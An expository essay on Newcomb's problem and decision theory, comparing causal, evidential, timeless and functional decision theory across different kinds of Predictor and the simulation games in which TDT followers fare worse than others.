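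Yudkowsky has two main reasons for drawing the arrow from Andy's computation to the Predictor's forecast. First, altering Andy's computation would alter the forecast, but altering the forecast would not alter Andy. Second, whether the Predictor's approximation goes wrong in this case is a fact about the world that someone could discover. He compares such forecasts to a probabilistic test for prime numbers. A composite number passes each round with a probability of at most 1/4, so it passes ten random rounds less than once in a million times. Passing is therefore excellent evidence, though not proof, of the mathematical fact that a number is prime.

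He still calls the arrow "somewhat ad-hoc", because these diagrams were not designed to represent uncertainty about related mathematical statements. He adds that if the arrow led an agent to take seriously a world she could know to be inconsistent, decision theorists would have to discard it and look for something better.

Andy may also be unsure which method the Predictor uses. Yudkowsky represents this uncertainty by adding to the diagram a variable that switches the link between the two computations on or off. If g is Andy's probability that the link exists, and the forecast is unrelated to his decision without it, then his expected gain from taking one box is g × $1,000,000 − $1,000, which is positive if g is above 1/1,000. A follower of CDT needed about the same probability of being the simulated instance, but Andy doesn't have to believe that the Predictor contains anyone who might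 be him.

Yudkowsky and Soares describe the link more loosely in *Functional Decision Theory*. The Predictor needs only an accurate representation of the agent's decision function, and doesn't have to compute the function itself. The representation, which could be a mental model, notes on scratch paper or a computer simulation, gives the agent a "twin" inside the Predictor's mind. They call this link *subjunctive dependence*. Two calculators of different designs that add the same numbers both depend on the sum in this way, and an occasional fault weakens the link without removing it. Levinstein and Soares (2020) also base FDT on this notion in *Cheating Death in Damascus*.

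Yudkowsky and Soares contrast the Predictor with a lesion that makes people want to smoke and also gives them cancer, but does not predict what anyone will decide. As evidence that the difference matters, they note that a follower of CDT would gladly commit to taking one box before the Predictor examines her. She has no reason to commit to not smoking, because that would not remove the lesion.

### A Predictor that knows only your nationality

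In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill argues that most Predictors would be more like the lesion in the smoking lesion problem. For example, Scots might tend to take one box and the English both, and the Predictor might go by nationality. Or the Predictor might paint the clear box green because it knows that green is the chooser's favourite colour and that she will struggle to leave the box behind. Neither Predictor represents the chooser's algorithm, so FDT should treat the correlation as a mere statistical regularity and recommend taking both boxes. But FDT's supporters motivate the theory largely by the appeal of taking one box.

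Abram Demski, a researcher who commented on MacAskill's draft, suggested that supporters could accept this result. MacAskill replied that the theory would then lose much of its motivation, because the case for one-boxing never seemed to depend on how the Predictor makes its forecast.

In MacAskill's nationality example, EDT and FDT recommend different choices only if the chooser doesn't know which nation favours which choice. A Scottish chooser who knows that the Predictor fills the box for Scots already knows that the million is there, so a follower of EDT would take both boxes, as a follower of FDT would. Neal makes the same criticism of a published story about an oracle who asks a contestant only whether she is a graduate student in philosophy. She is, and she knows that her fellow students overwhelmingly favour taking both boxes, so she can work out that the closed box is empty before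 she chooses.

The commitment test supports Demski's answer here, since no commitment changes where a person comes from. However, the test can miss a real link. Cooper and colleagues imagined a Predictor that works from a person's DNA at birth. No later commitment can affect this Predictor, but it might still use the DNA to work out how that person will reason.

MacAskill also objects that there is no sharp line between a statistical regularity and a prediction. Suppose some physical condition makes people take one box and, separately, causes money to appear in the box. FDT then recommends taking both boxes. Now suppose instead that another agent notices the condition, sees that the chooser will take one box, and puts the money in. Supporters of FDT would presumably now recommend taking one box. MacAskill imagines a series of cases in which this agent understands a little less each time,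 until it is only a mechanism. The recommendation has to change somewhere in the series, and he finds it implausible that such a tiny physical difference could change what is rational.

A theory can switch its advice without being at fault. EDT does so at an accuracy of 0.5005, where the two choices are worth the same. If the chooser is unsure whether a link exists, her gain from taking one box shrinks steadily as g falls and reaches zero when g is 1/1,000, so the advice changes where the two choices are worth nearly the same. But if she knows that one step in the series removes the link completely, her gain drops from $999,000 to −$1,000 at that step. To avoid this drop, FDT needs an account of partial dependence, and Yudkowsky's arrow is only a makeshift one.

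### Is there a fact about which algorithm is running?

MacAskill's more fundamental objection compares an ordinary calculator with a foreign one that shows a minus sign wherever the first shows none, and none wherever the first shows one. If the sign means the same in both countries, the calculators run different algorithms. If it means the opposite abroad, they run the same algorithm and differ only in notation. MacAskill thinks there are only two physical processes here, with no further fact about which algorithm either is "really" running. He concludes that whether the Predictor ran the chooser's algorithm also depends on an arbitrary interpretation, and so does FDT's advice.

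The calculators themselves pose little problem for TDT. The diagram requires only that someone who has inspected both machines can infer one display from the other, which is possible however one reads the sign. Similarly, a Predictor that writes "two" whenever it expects the chooser to take one box forecasts as well as one that writes "one", provided it fills the box to match its expectation.

A harder version of the objection starts from philosophical accounts of what it is for a physical process to perform a computation. On most of these accounts, the process's physical states must correspond to computational states, but there are so many ways to match them that almost any complicated process runs many algorithms at once. MacAskill imagines that some part of the US economy happens to match the structure of the agent's algorithm. If the agent supposes that her algorithm gives a different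 output, she must also suppose a different economy, and that difference could far outweigh the money in the boxes.

A supporter can answer that nobody could look at the economy and learn what the agent will choose unless they had used her choice to construct the match. Yudkowsky introduced logical nodes to represent what a person could infer about one machine from another, and by that standard the economy doesn't belong in the diagram. The reply is reasonable, but it makes "the same computation" depend partly on what the agent knows, and it falls well short of the general account MacAskill asks for.

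Other replies concern how much of a person the Predictor must capture. Soares holds that the small decision procedure, not the whole person, has other instances, so the Predictor can ignore a person's childhood and taste in music unless she consults them in making this choice. The writer Chris Leong similarly argues that a simulation need only match the choice. Both views conflict with Aaronson's idea that anything able to predict a person must in effect contain her.

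*Timeless Decision Theory* applies a similar idea to the gum-chewing problem. Mary asks whether Mary should chew gum, and Norman asks whether Norman should. The questions are the same when "I" replaces the names, and Yudkowsky treats Mary's and Norman's reasoning as one computation at a suitable level of abstraction.

A prediction has to do more than match an agent's choice. A sticker that reads "one box" matches the choice of every one-boxer, but it isn't a forecast, because it would read the same if the agent had decided to take both boxes. The match has to hold for either decision she might make, which brings back the original difficulty of explaining what "would" means. A smaller procedure is also shared by more people, so the agent has to decide how many other people's choices to treat as her own.

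### What else changes with the answer?

Schwarz raises the difficulty about "would" in *On Functional Decision Theory*, his review of the paper by Yudkowsky and Soares. Under FDT, the agent supposes that a mathematical function gives an output it does not actually give. When mathematicians suppose something false in order to refute it, they accept everything that follows from it, and anything follows from a contradiction. By that standard, if FDT recommended both boxes, the closed box would be empty, but it would also contain a million dollars and a round square. MacAskill raises a similar worry about supposing that 6288 + 1048 is not 7336, and pictures a world with completely different laws of physics and nothing of value in it.

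Yudkowsky's earlier answer was that the agent does not yet know which output is impossible. That explains how she can consider both outputs without contradicting herself, but not which other facts to change when she supposes a different output. Schwarz asks, for example, whether she may hold fixed what FDT recommends in other problems. If she can't, she might choose an act in this problem because of the benefits of a different act in another. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that they have no general account of these suppositions.

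Schwarz wonders why the agent doesn't just suppose that she is the kind of person who takes one box. This supposition involves nothing impossible, since such people could exist, and a Predictor with only a rough model might well respond to what kind of person she is. But the proposal also has to specify what else changes. Someone who supposes that she is the kind of person who avoids gum may also suppose that she lacks the harmful gene, which is the mistake TDT was meant to prevent.

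Schwarz's own counterexample concerns a man deciding whether to have a child. He knows that a child would make him miserable, but he would rather exist miserably than not exist. He also has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT advised against having children, he would probably never have been born, so FDT advises him to have a child. A CDT follower in his position has no child and is much happier. One reader replied that the story becomes inconsistent if every generation faces the same choice and is certain to choose alike. Schwarz answered that he meant a case where father and son only probably choose alike.

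The example depends on whether the father's decision counts as the same one. Strictly, it doesn't, because a computation includes its inputs, and the two men had different memories and lived at different times. But a Predictor with a rough model doesn't have the chooser's exact inputs either. A supporter of timeless decision theory who ignores small differences to take one box needs a reason to count them in the father's case.

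FDT's supporters can't settle the matter by pointing to its winnings either. MacAskill complains that Yudkowsky and Soares don't make clear whether they are assessing acts, agents or decision procedures, and the theories' ranking can depend on which they assess. Schwarz accepts that an engineer might want an agent that resists blackmail and cooperates with its twin, but he would build one that follows CDT and has different desires, such as a strong sense of pride or as much concern for its twin as for itself. This agent would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but Schwarz thinks such situations practically never arise.

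### A Predictor that people could build

Neal argues that someone with enough money and few scruples could set up a real Newcomb problem today. The Predictor would sort people into 16 categories using four yes-or-no facts, such as facts about where they were born, whether they have taken a philosophy course, how tall they are and how large their brains are. The Predictor needs to know how common each category is and how often its members take one box. Philosophy students probably differ from other people in how much they like popcorn, and Neal sees no reason why they wouldn't also differ in how they choose between boxes.

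In one of his examples, 80% of people are in a category where 5% take one box, and the other 20% are in a category where 55% do. If the Predictor always forecasts the more common choice in a person's category, it is right about 89% of the two-boxers but only 73% of the one-boxers. To be equally accurate with one-boxers and two-boxers, it forecasts one box for everyone in the smaller category and for a random 14% of the larger. It is then right about 77% of each.

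The Predictor can't collect its data by asking people what they would do, since they might choose differently with real money in front of them. It has to convince a sample of people that they are playing the real game against a Predictor of some stated accuracy, perhaps by bribing others to pose as satisfied past players. If the data from their choices doesn't let it predict that accurately, it tries again with new people and a lower stated accuracy. Once the stated accuracy matches the accuracy it can achieve, it can run the game honestly.

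Neal's accuracies are illustrative, but one experiment suggests they are realistic. In 1992 the psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky told 40 people that a computer program had predicted their choice in a Newcomb problem from their answers to earlier questions. There was no such program, but 65% took one box. The researchers later found that a simple rule based on the earlier answers would have correctly predicted the choices of 70% of the one-boxers and 71% of the two-boxers. Neal thinks this is probably an overestimate, because they tested the rule on the same 40 people they used to find it. The true accuracy could be much lower and still exceed the 50.05% at which EDT and CDT diverge.

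Yudkowsky is more hopeful than Neal about how accurately a Predictor could forecast choices without simulating anyone. If he heard that someone could talk to a person for an hour and then predict their choice with 90% accuracy, he would be sceptical but open to persuasion. Neal also expects accuracy to rise as the Predictor uses more facts about each person, but he doesn't expect it to become nearly perfect without simulation.

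The chooser must also believe that the stated accuracy applies to her. She can reasonably believe this if she doesn't know her category, or if she knows it but has no idea how its members choose. Suppose the overall accuracy is 70%, and she knows that her category contains 60% of the population but not how its members choose. Neal calculates that she should think the forecast of her own choice is about 73% likely to be right, or 66% if she is in a category containing the other 40%. Either probability is high enough for a follower of EDT to take one box.

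### One forecast for everybody

Neal thinks it is rational to take both boxes from such a Predictor, and he builds up to this conclusion from simpler cases, starting with the smoking lesion. Nearly everyone agrees that a person who enjoys smoking should smoke in that case. To block the reply that she has already learned about the lesion from her craving, Neal changes the story so that everyone's desire to smoke is equally strong and the lesion instead affects which decision rule a person follows. He still thinks she should smoke.

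He next considers an *impersonal* Newcomb problem, in which the Predictor finds out what most people in the population choose and makes the same forecast for everybody. If most take one box, it puts $1,000,000 in every closed box. If most take both, it leaves every closed box empty. The chooser knows the size of the majority, say 80%, but not which choice the majority makes.

Suppose she considers herself typical and initially thinks the two possibilities equally likely. If she takes one box, she should be 80% confident that most people do, and so 80% confident that the million is there. Under EDT, taking one box therefore has an expected value of $800,000 and taking both has an expected value of $201,000, but CDT still recommends taking both.

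Everyone's closed box has the same contents here, so one-boxers can't ask two-boxers "Why aren't you rich?" as they can in the standard problem. Whatever the majority does, each two-boxer leaves with $1,000 more than each one-boxer. One-boxers expect to be rich only because they take their own choice as a sign of what most people do.

Neal then returns to the standard problem with an imaginary town of Norwegians and Italians, where the Predictor is right 80% of the time. The two groups differ in religion, food and the books they have read. Any of these differences might explain the Predictor's success, and the chooser doesn't know which does. Neal argues that if she knew exactly how her choice and the forecast were connected, she would see that she should take both boxes, whatever the connection was, and so she should also take both when she doesn't know.

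The philosopher John Pollock argued along similar lines that nobody should pay $500 for a genetic test that reveals what the Predictor forecast, since taking both boxes would be rational whatever the result. Arif Ahmed, a defender of EDT, replies that the test changes the problem, because the agent's choice is evidence about what is in the box only before the test. He sees nothing wrong with choosing differently before and after it, and thinks Pollock assumes that EDT is false.

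Neal's argument is persuasive to someone already inclined toward causal reasoning in the smoking case. But a follower of EDT can reject the intermediate steps, and Neal expects that some people would take one box even in the impersonal problem. Also, when the Predictor returns to individual forecasts, one-boxers again tend to leave with more money than two-boxers.

A follower of TDT can accept most of what Neal says about statistical Predictors, since neither nationality nor brain volume depends on her decision. But the Predictor's data come from people who believed they faced the same choice, and some of them may have reasoned exactly as she does. Suppose that 40% of the population take one box and 40% take both, each for their own reasons, and the remaining 20% reason as she does. If that reasoning leads to one box, 60% of people take one box and the Predictor fills every closed box. If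 it leads to both, only 40% take one box and every closed box is empty. She therefore compares $1,000,000 with $1,000 and takes one box, even in the impersonal problem.

Two-boxers in that population still get $1,000 more than one-boxers. But if the 20% had all reasoned their way to taking both boxes, they would have received $1,000 each instead of $1,000,000. Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar point about elections, where they expect followers of FDT to vote as a bloc. Such cases are probably uncommon. With a majority of 80%, 60% of the population would have to share her reasoning for it to account for the result by itself, and few people outside philosophy have heard of TDT.

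### What each theory recommends

In the table, the chooser wants the real player to be rich, the prizes are the usual ones, and the Predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time where the forecast is individual. The first CDT column applies to a chooser who is certain that she is real, and the second to one who takes seriously the possibility that she is part of the forecasting process. If the Predictor uses a proof or a rough model, that process may not contain anyone she could be. Cooper and colleagues suggested that she might count as a copy anything that is sure to act as she does, which would lead her to take one box.

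The entries for EDT are disputed where the forecast rests on statistics. Ellery Eells argued that a rational chooser who knows her own beliefs and desires learns nothing more about the forecast from her act, so she takes both boxes under EDT too. Neal replies that this holds only if everyone who plays is perfectly rational. TDT's advice is disputed for rough models because of MacAskill's objections, and for statistical forecasts because the people in the data may share the chooser's reasoning.

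| How the Predictor makes its forecast | CDT, certain of being real | CDT, with self-locating doubt | EDT | TDT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It runs an exact copy of her | both boxes | one box | one box | one box |
| It proves what she will choose by a shortcut | both boxes | both boxes (disputed) | one box | one box |
| It uses a rough model of her reasoning | both boxes | both boxes (disputed) | one box | one box (disputed) |
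| It uses statistics, and she doesn't know what they imply about her | both boxes | both boxes | one box (disputed) | both boxes (disputed) |
| It uses statistics, and she knows what it forecast | both boxes | both boxes | both boxes | both boxes (disputed) |
| It makes one forecast for everybody | both boxes | both boxes | one box (disputed) | both boxes (disputed) |

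## Problems in which only some agents could be the simulation

The Predictors described so far try to predict what the person in front of the boxes will choose, even if they know little about her. The 2012 blog post *Problematic Problems for TDT* describes two games in which the Predictor instead simulates a follower of TDT, no matter who is actually choosing. Followers of TDT do worse than everybody else in both games, although the Predictor never checks which theory the chooser follows.

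### Two boxes and ten boxes

The first game uses the usual two boxes. The Predictor truthfully announces that it has already simulated a TDT agent playing this game. It put $1,000,000 in the closed box if that agent took one box and left it empty if the agent took both.

A chooser who follows TDT knows that the simulated agent reasoned as she does, so she compares $1,000,000 with $1,000 and takes one box. A follower of CDT takes both boxes, as usual. So does a follower of EDT, because she can work out that the simulated agent took one box and the million is there whatever she does. Both leave with $1,001,000. If the clear box holds $900,000, the TDT follower still takes only the closed box and gets $1,000,000, while the others leave with $1,900,000.

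The second game has ten numbered boxes, one of which contains $1,000,000, and the chooser may take only one box. The Predictor has simulated a TDT agent many times and put the money in the box that the agent is least likely to take. If several boxes tie, it uses the one with the lowest number.

The money is in the box that a TDT follower is least likely to take. With ten boxes, she takes that box with a probability of at most 10%, so her best strategy is to take each box with equal probability, which gives her a 10% chance of winning. All ten boxes then tie for least likely, so the money is in box 1. Anyone else can follow this reasoning, take box 1 and win for certain. With a thousand boxes, the TDT follower's chance falls to one in a thousand.

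### Knowing that the simulation is somebody else

Readers of the post pointed out that the other agents, unlike the TDT follower, know they are not the Predictor's simulation. The simulated agent follows TDT, so an EDT follower can be certain that she is real, but a TDT follower cannot. If a real TDT follower had proof that she was real and the simulated agent did not, she would take both boxes in the first game and box 1 in the second.

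This explains EDT's success better than it explains CDT's. A CDT follower who is certain that she is real takes both boxes no matter whom the Predictor simulated. Taking both boxes costs her $999,000 in the ordinary Newcomb problem but happens to be the right choice here.

She also benefits from the TDT follower's reasoning, because it leads the Predictor to fill the closed box. If the Predictor simulates a two-boxing CDT agent instead, the closed box is empty for everyone. A TDT follower who works this out takes both boxes and gets $1,000, like everybody else.

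The post also raises the possibility that a TDT follower who expected to play the first game would want to turn herself into a CDT follower beforehand. The switch would gain her $1,000 if the Predictor still simulated a TDT agent. This is awkward for TDT's supporters, who had counted it as an advantage that a TDT follower never wishes she used a different procedure.

### Alice and Bob

Many programs fit the description "an agent who follows TDT". One of the post's readers imagined two such programs, Alice and Bob, that can read their own source code. They are identical except for a comment (a line of text that doesn't affect how the program runs) giving each program's name.

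Suppose the Predictor reveals that it simulated Alice. If Alice is the real chooser, she can't rule out being the simulation, so she takes one box. If Bob is the real chooser, he compares the simulated program's code with his own, sees a different name, and concludes that he is real. The simulated Alice would have seen no difference, so Bob can act on the one he sees without changing her choice. He takes both boxes and gets $1,001,000.

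Other readers worried about what would happen if Alice and Bob then met in a Prisoner's Dilemma. If a different comment is enough to separate their decisions, they might defect against each other. Agents that follow TDT would become "CliqueBots", programs that cooperate only with their exact copies, and the theory would lose one of its main attractions.

The reply was that Bob can tell the two situations apart by considering what Alice sees. As the table shows, he sees the same code in both, but she doesn't.

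| | What Alice sees | What Bob sees |
|---|---|---|
| The Predictor simulated Alice | Code identical to hers | Code identical to his except for a comment |
| Alice and Bob play a Prisoner's Dilemma | Code identical to hers except for a comment | Code identical to his except for a comment |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both programs can describe the situation in the same words: "The other player is like me except for a comment." They then have the same input, so they make the same choice, and both do better if that choice is to cooperate.

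One reader objected that Bob was treating Alice as the same as himself when it suited him and as different when it didn't. But Bob can describe Alice the same way in both games, as a program with his algorithm and a different comment. Two programs with the same algorithm can still act differently if they face different problems. Bob can also follow a single policy in both games, taking both boxes if the simulated code differs from his own and cooperating with a program that differs from his only by a comment. If Alice follows the same policy, Bob gains $1,000 and Alice loses nothing.

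The arrangement depends on both programs leaving their names out of the description. If Bob's input were "I am Bob and I am playing Alice", Alice's would be different, and he would need another reason to expect her to choose as he does. Most differences between programs are also harder to ignore than a difference in comments. One reader imagined a version of TDT that acts differently only when a walrus is nearby. With no walrus in the room, it should choose as ordinary TDT does, but a program that relies on this has to prove that the two choices match without first working out either one, which is very hard in general.

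Later work suggests that cooperation doesn't require exact copies. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) uses the logic of mathematical provability to design programs that can read each other's source code and cooperate without being identical. These programs never cooperate with an opponent that defects. The paper doesn't settle whether one program could cooperate with its near-twin and also take both boxes when the Predictor has simulated that twin.

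### Are these problems fair?

*Problematic Problems for TDT* describes its games as fair because the payoff depends on which boxes the agent takes and not on how she decides. It contrasts them with a game in which the Predictor leaves the closed box empty for anyone who follows TDT. In *Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky considers a similar Predictor who hates the followers of some theory Q and leaves their boxes empty whatever they do. Q's followers would earn less than other people, but this would not be a criticism of their decisions.

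His concept of a decision-determined problem is meant to exclude such cases. It restricts the *mechanism*, the steps that lead from the agent to her payoff. Each step may depend on the agent only through how she chooses in a decision she really faces at some point in the problem. The mechanism may include chance, but it may not depend on her algorithm, genes or name. Nozick's original version of Newcomb's problem is not decision-determined, because the Predictor leaves the box empty for anyone it expects to decide by tossing a coin.

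Yudkowsky uses a vaccine example to show that a result may not depend on the choice alone, even if everyone who made the same choice has so far got the same result. Vaccine A makes everyone ill for a week. Vaccine B makes people with one gene ill for a month and people with another gene ill for a day. If only people with the first gene have ever taken B, the result will appear to depend on the choice alone. But someone who knows she has the second gene would be foolish to copy the others and take A.

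Whether the first of the two games passes Yudkowsky's test depends on how one treats the simulated agent's choice. If one treats it as a settled fact, the closed box is full, and every chooser, including a TDT follower, would get $1,000,000 for taking one box and $1,001,000 for taking both. Her payoff then depends only on which boxes she takes, so the game is fair and the TDT follower chooses badly.

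But the TDT follower thinks that if she decided differently, the simulated agent would have too. If the simulated agent's choice is allowed to vary in this way, the payoffs depend on who is choosing:

| | One box | Both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| She follows TDT | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| She follows another theory | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |

The game is then not decision-determined, so TDT's loss doesn't contradict Yudkowsky's claim about the problems on which his agents do best. But this defence uses TDT's own way of imagining alternatives to decide which tests of TDT are fair. Defenders of CDT can do the same. They hold the contents of the closed box fixed when they imagine a different choice, so they complain that Newcomb's problem offers one-boxers better options than it offers two-boxers.

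Some readers wanted to tighten the definition so that any game in which the Predictor simulates a particular theory would count as unfair. That rule would be hard to apply, because a Predictor could go through TDT's reasoning without anyone recognising it as TDT.

### The coin-flip version

A comment on *Sneaky Strategies for TDT*, a follow-up post, describes a game that treats CDT and TDT alike. The Predictor tosses a fair coin to decide whether to simulate a CDT agent or a TDT agent, and fills the closed box only if the simulated agent takes one box. The table shows what a real chooser can expect, depending on what CDT and TDT agents do.

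| TDT agents take | CDT agents take | A TDT agent expects | A CDT agent expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| one box | both boxes | $500,000 | $501,000 |
| both boxes | both boxes | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| one box | one box | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| both boxes | one box | $501,000 | $500,000 |

The first row is the expected result. (The comment gives the TDT agent's average as $500,500, an arithmetic error.) The CDT agent does better by $1,000, and this can't be blamed on a Predictor that singles out TDT. Yet if the TDT agent switched to taking both boxes, the closed box would be empty after either result of the toss, and her expected payoff would fall by $499,000. The CDT agent's would fall by $500,000, so the switch would only remove the CDT agent's lead.

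Taking both boxes also costs the CDT agent $499,000, since she could expect $1,000,000 if CDT agents took one box. As one reader put it, her mistake happens to cost her less than it costs the TDT agent. She ends up with more money because the TDT agents' choice causes the box to be filled half the time for everyone, while her choice never causes it to be filled.

The CDT agent's lead also depends on her being certain that she is real. She can be certain in the post's first game, because the Predictor simulates only a TDT agent. Here the Predictor simulates a CDT agent half the time. If she uses thirding, she gives probability 1/3 to being that simulation, as she did with the Predictor that was right 75% of the time. She therefore takes one box, provided she cares about the real chooser's money. The TDT agents also take one box, which puts everyone in the third row.

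### Sneaky strategies

*Sneaky Strategies for TDT* considers several ways TDT agents might avoid losing these games. One generalises Bob's reasoning so that an agent takes both boxes if it can prove that it is not the simulated agent, and otherwise takes one. The Predictor could make this proof easy by revealing the full code of the simulated program, including its beliefs, goals and limits on time and memory. Any program that finds a difference between that code and its own then gets $1,001,000.

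The strategy has two weaknesses besides the worry about cooperation. The program that the Predictor simulated still can't take both boxes safely. The Predictor can also keep the code secret and say only that it picked an agent at random from a large population. A TDT follower should then take one box if the chance that the Predictor picked a TDT agent is above 1/1,000, and a CDT agent who takes both boxes will again get $1,000 more than she does.

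A more aggressive proposal, which the post calls "TDT uber alles", is never to let followers of another theory earn more than TDT agents. In the first game, TDT agents would take both boxes so that everyone got $1,000. Each would give up $999,000 to close a gap of $1,000, in the hope that a theory whose followers never lose will spread and eventually benefit them. One reader replied that this makes sense if holding back a competitor is worth that much to the agent. Otherwise, she does better to take the million, even though the competitor gains more.

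The ten-box game allows cleverer strategies. Each TDT program could use its own code to derive a number, 1 or 2, so that half of all programs get each number, and then always take the box with that number. If the simulated program's number is 1, it never takes any other box, so the tie-break puts the money in box 2. If its number is 2, the money is in box 1. A real chooser who doesn't know which program the Predictor simulated has an even chance of winning, and a CDT agent can do no better.

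The Predictor can defeat this plan by pooling the choices of many TDT programs and putting the money in the box the group is least likely to take. The programs then do best by taking all ten boxes equally often, which gives each a 10% chance of getting the money, while everyone else takes box 1.

Small changes in what the Predictor reveals make a large difference, however. Suppose it tells each chooser which program it simulated. It also simulated that program many times, and each time it named a different program, drawn at random, as the simulated one. Every TDT program could then derive an *unlucky* number from 1 to 10 for each program and take the box with the named program's number. If that number is also its own, it would very occasionally take another box instead. Over many simulations, each program takes the box with its own unlucky number slightly less often than any other. The money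 is therefore in the box with the simulated program's unlucky number, and a real chooser who follows this rule finds it almost every time. In other variants that readers worked out, the best chance they found of getting the money was 10%, 50% or about 91%.

### Can any theory be best?

Other theories share this weakness. Readers of *Problematic Problems for TDT* noticed that a Predictor can run the ten-box game with any theory in TDT's place. That theory's followers will win at most 10% of the time, and anyone who can work out what they do will win every time. For theories that don't randomise, two options are enough. The Predictor works out which option the theory recommends in this game and gives the larger prize to anyone who chooses the other.

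Adding a special rule for this game doesn't help for long, because the Predictor can design another game that exploits the amended theory. One reader compared this to Gödel's incompleteness theorem, by which any consistent and reasonably strong set of axioms for arithmetic leaves some true statement unproved. Adding that statement as an axiom produces a new system, which has another true statement that it can't prove.

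*Improving the modal UDT optimality result* proves a weaker kind of optimality for a version of UDT that chooses by searching for proofs. This version looks for an act that it can prove would lead to the best outcome. If it finds none, it tries the second-best outcome, and so on. The theorem covers problems in which any two agents who act alike provably get the same outcome. On these problems, this version of UDT does at least as well as any rival theory of the same formal kind, provided it can prove what the rival would do and get.

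The theorem holds because, if UDT can prove that the rival's act leads to the rival's outcome, its search will reach that act unless it has already found one that leads to an outcome at least as good. This is compatible with the games above because a program that can prove more is a different program, and for every such program there is still a game it loses. It loses that game because it can't prove what a more successful rival would do, not because it compares its options badly.

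This suggests distinguishing between earning as much as one can and earning more than anyone else. One reader imagined a Newcomb problem in which every CDT agent also receives a billion dollars for taking part. A TDT agent can't match that, but she should still take one box and leave with $1,000,000 instead of $1,000. In the first game and the coin-flip version, she also earns the most that any decision of hers could earn, if the simulated agent's choice depends on her own.

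*Functional Decision Theory* rejects dominance as a neutral way to compare theories, since theories differ on what would happen if an agent acted differently. It proposes judging theories by how much their followers tend to earn in practice. But that also requires deciding how the agent's theory affects the forecast. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) considers cases ranging from a forecast that the agent's theory completely determines to one that it doesn't affect. Replacing CDT with a theory that recommends taking one box earns the agent more only if it raises the chance of a full box by more than 1 in 1,000. In the first game it doesn't raise the chance, because the Predictor simulates a TDT agent whatever theory the chooser follows.

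Comparisons of earnings can also count against FDT, TDT's successor, in more ordinary cases. FDT appears to recommend taking both boxes when the Predictor relies only on statistics about groups of people, although one-boxers tend to leave with more money. Neal points out that if "Why aren't you rich?" is a good argument against CDT, it is an equally good argument against FDT in that problem.

One reader thought it more important to find out which problems agents will actually face than to define fairness. Yudkowsky's best evidence on this point is Parfit's Hitchhiker. The driver only wants to know whether the rescue, which will cost him about $20, will be profitable, and he doesn't want to reward irrational people. People often try to predict each other this way, and they do somewhat better than chance. Another reader gave the example of a shopkeeper who lets an honest-looking customer take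 something home and pay the next day.

It is harder to think of someone who would simulate a TDT follower and then offer the boxes to somebody else, but *Sneaky Strategies for TDT* describes how this could happen even if the Predictor had no special interest in TDT. If most agents followed TDT, a Predictor that simulated agents at random would usually pick a TDT follower. These simulations would lead it to fill the closed box for everybody, and the few remaining two-boxers would each collect an extra $1,000.
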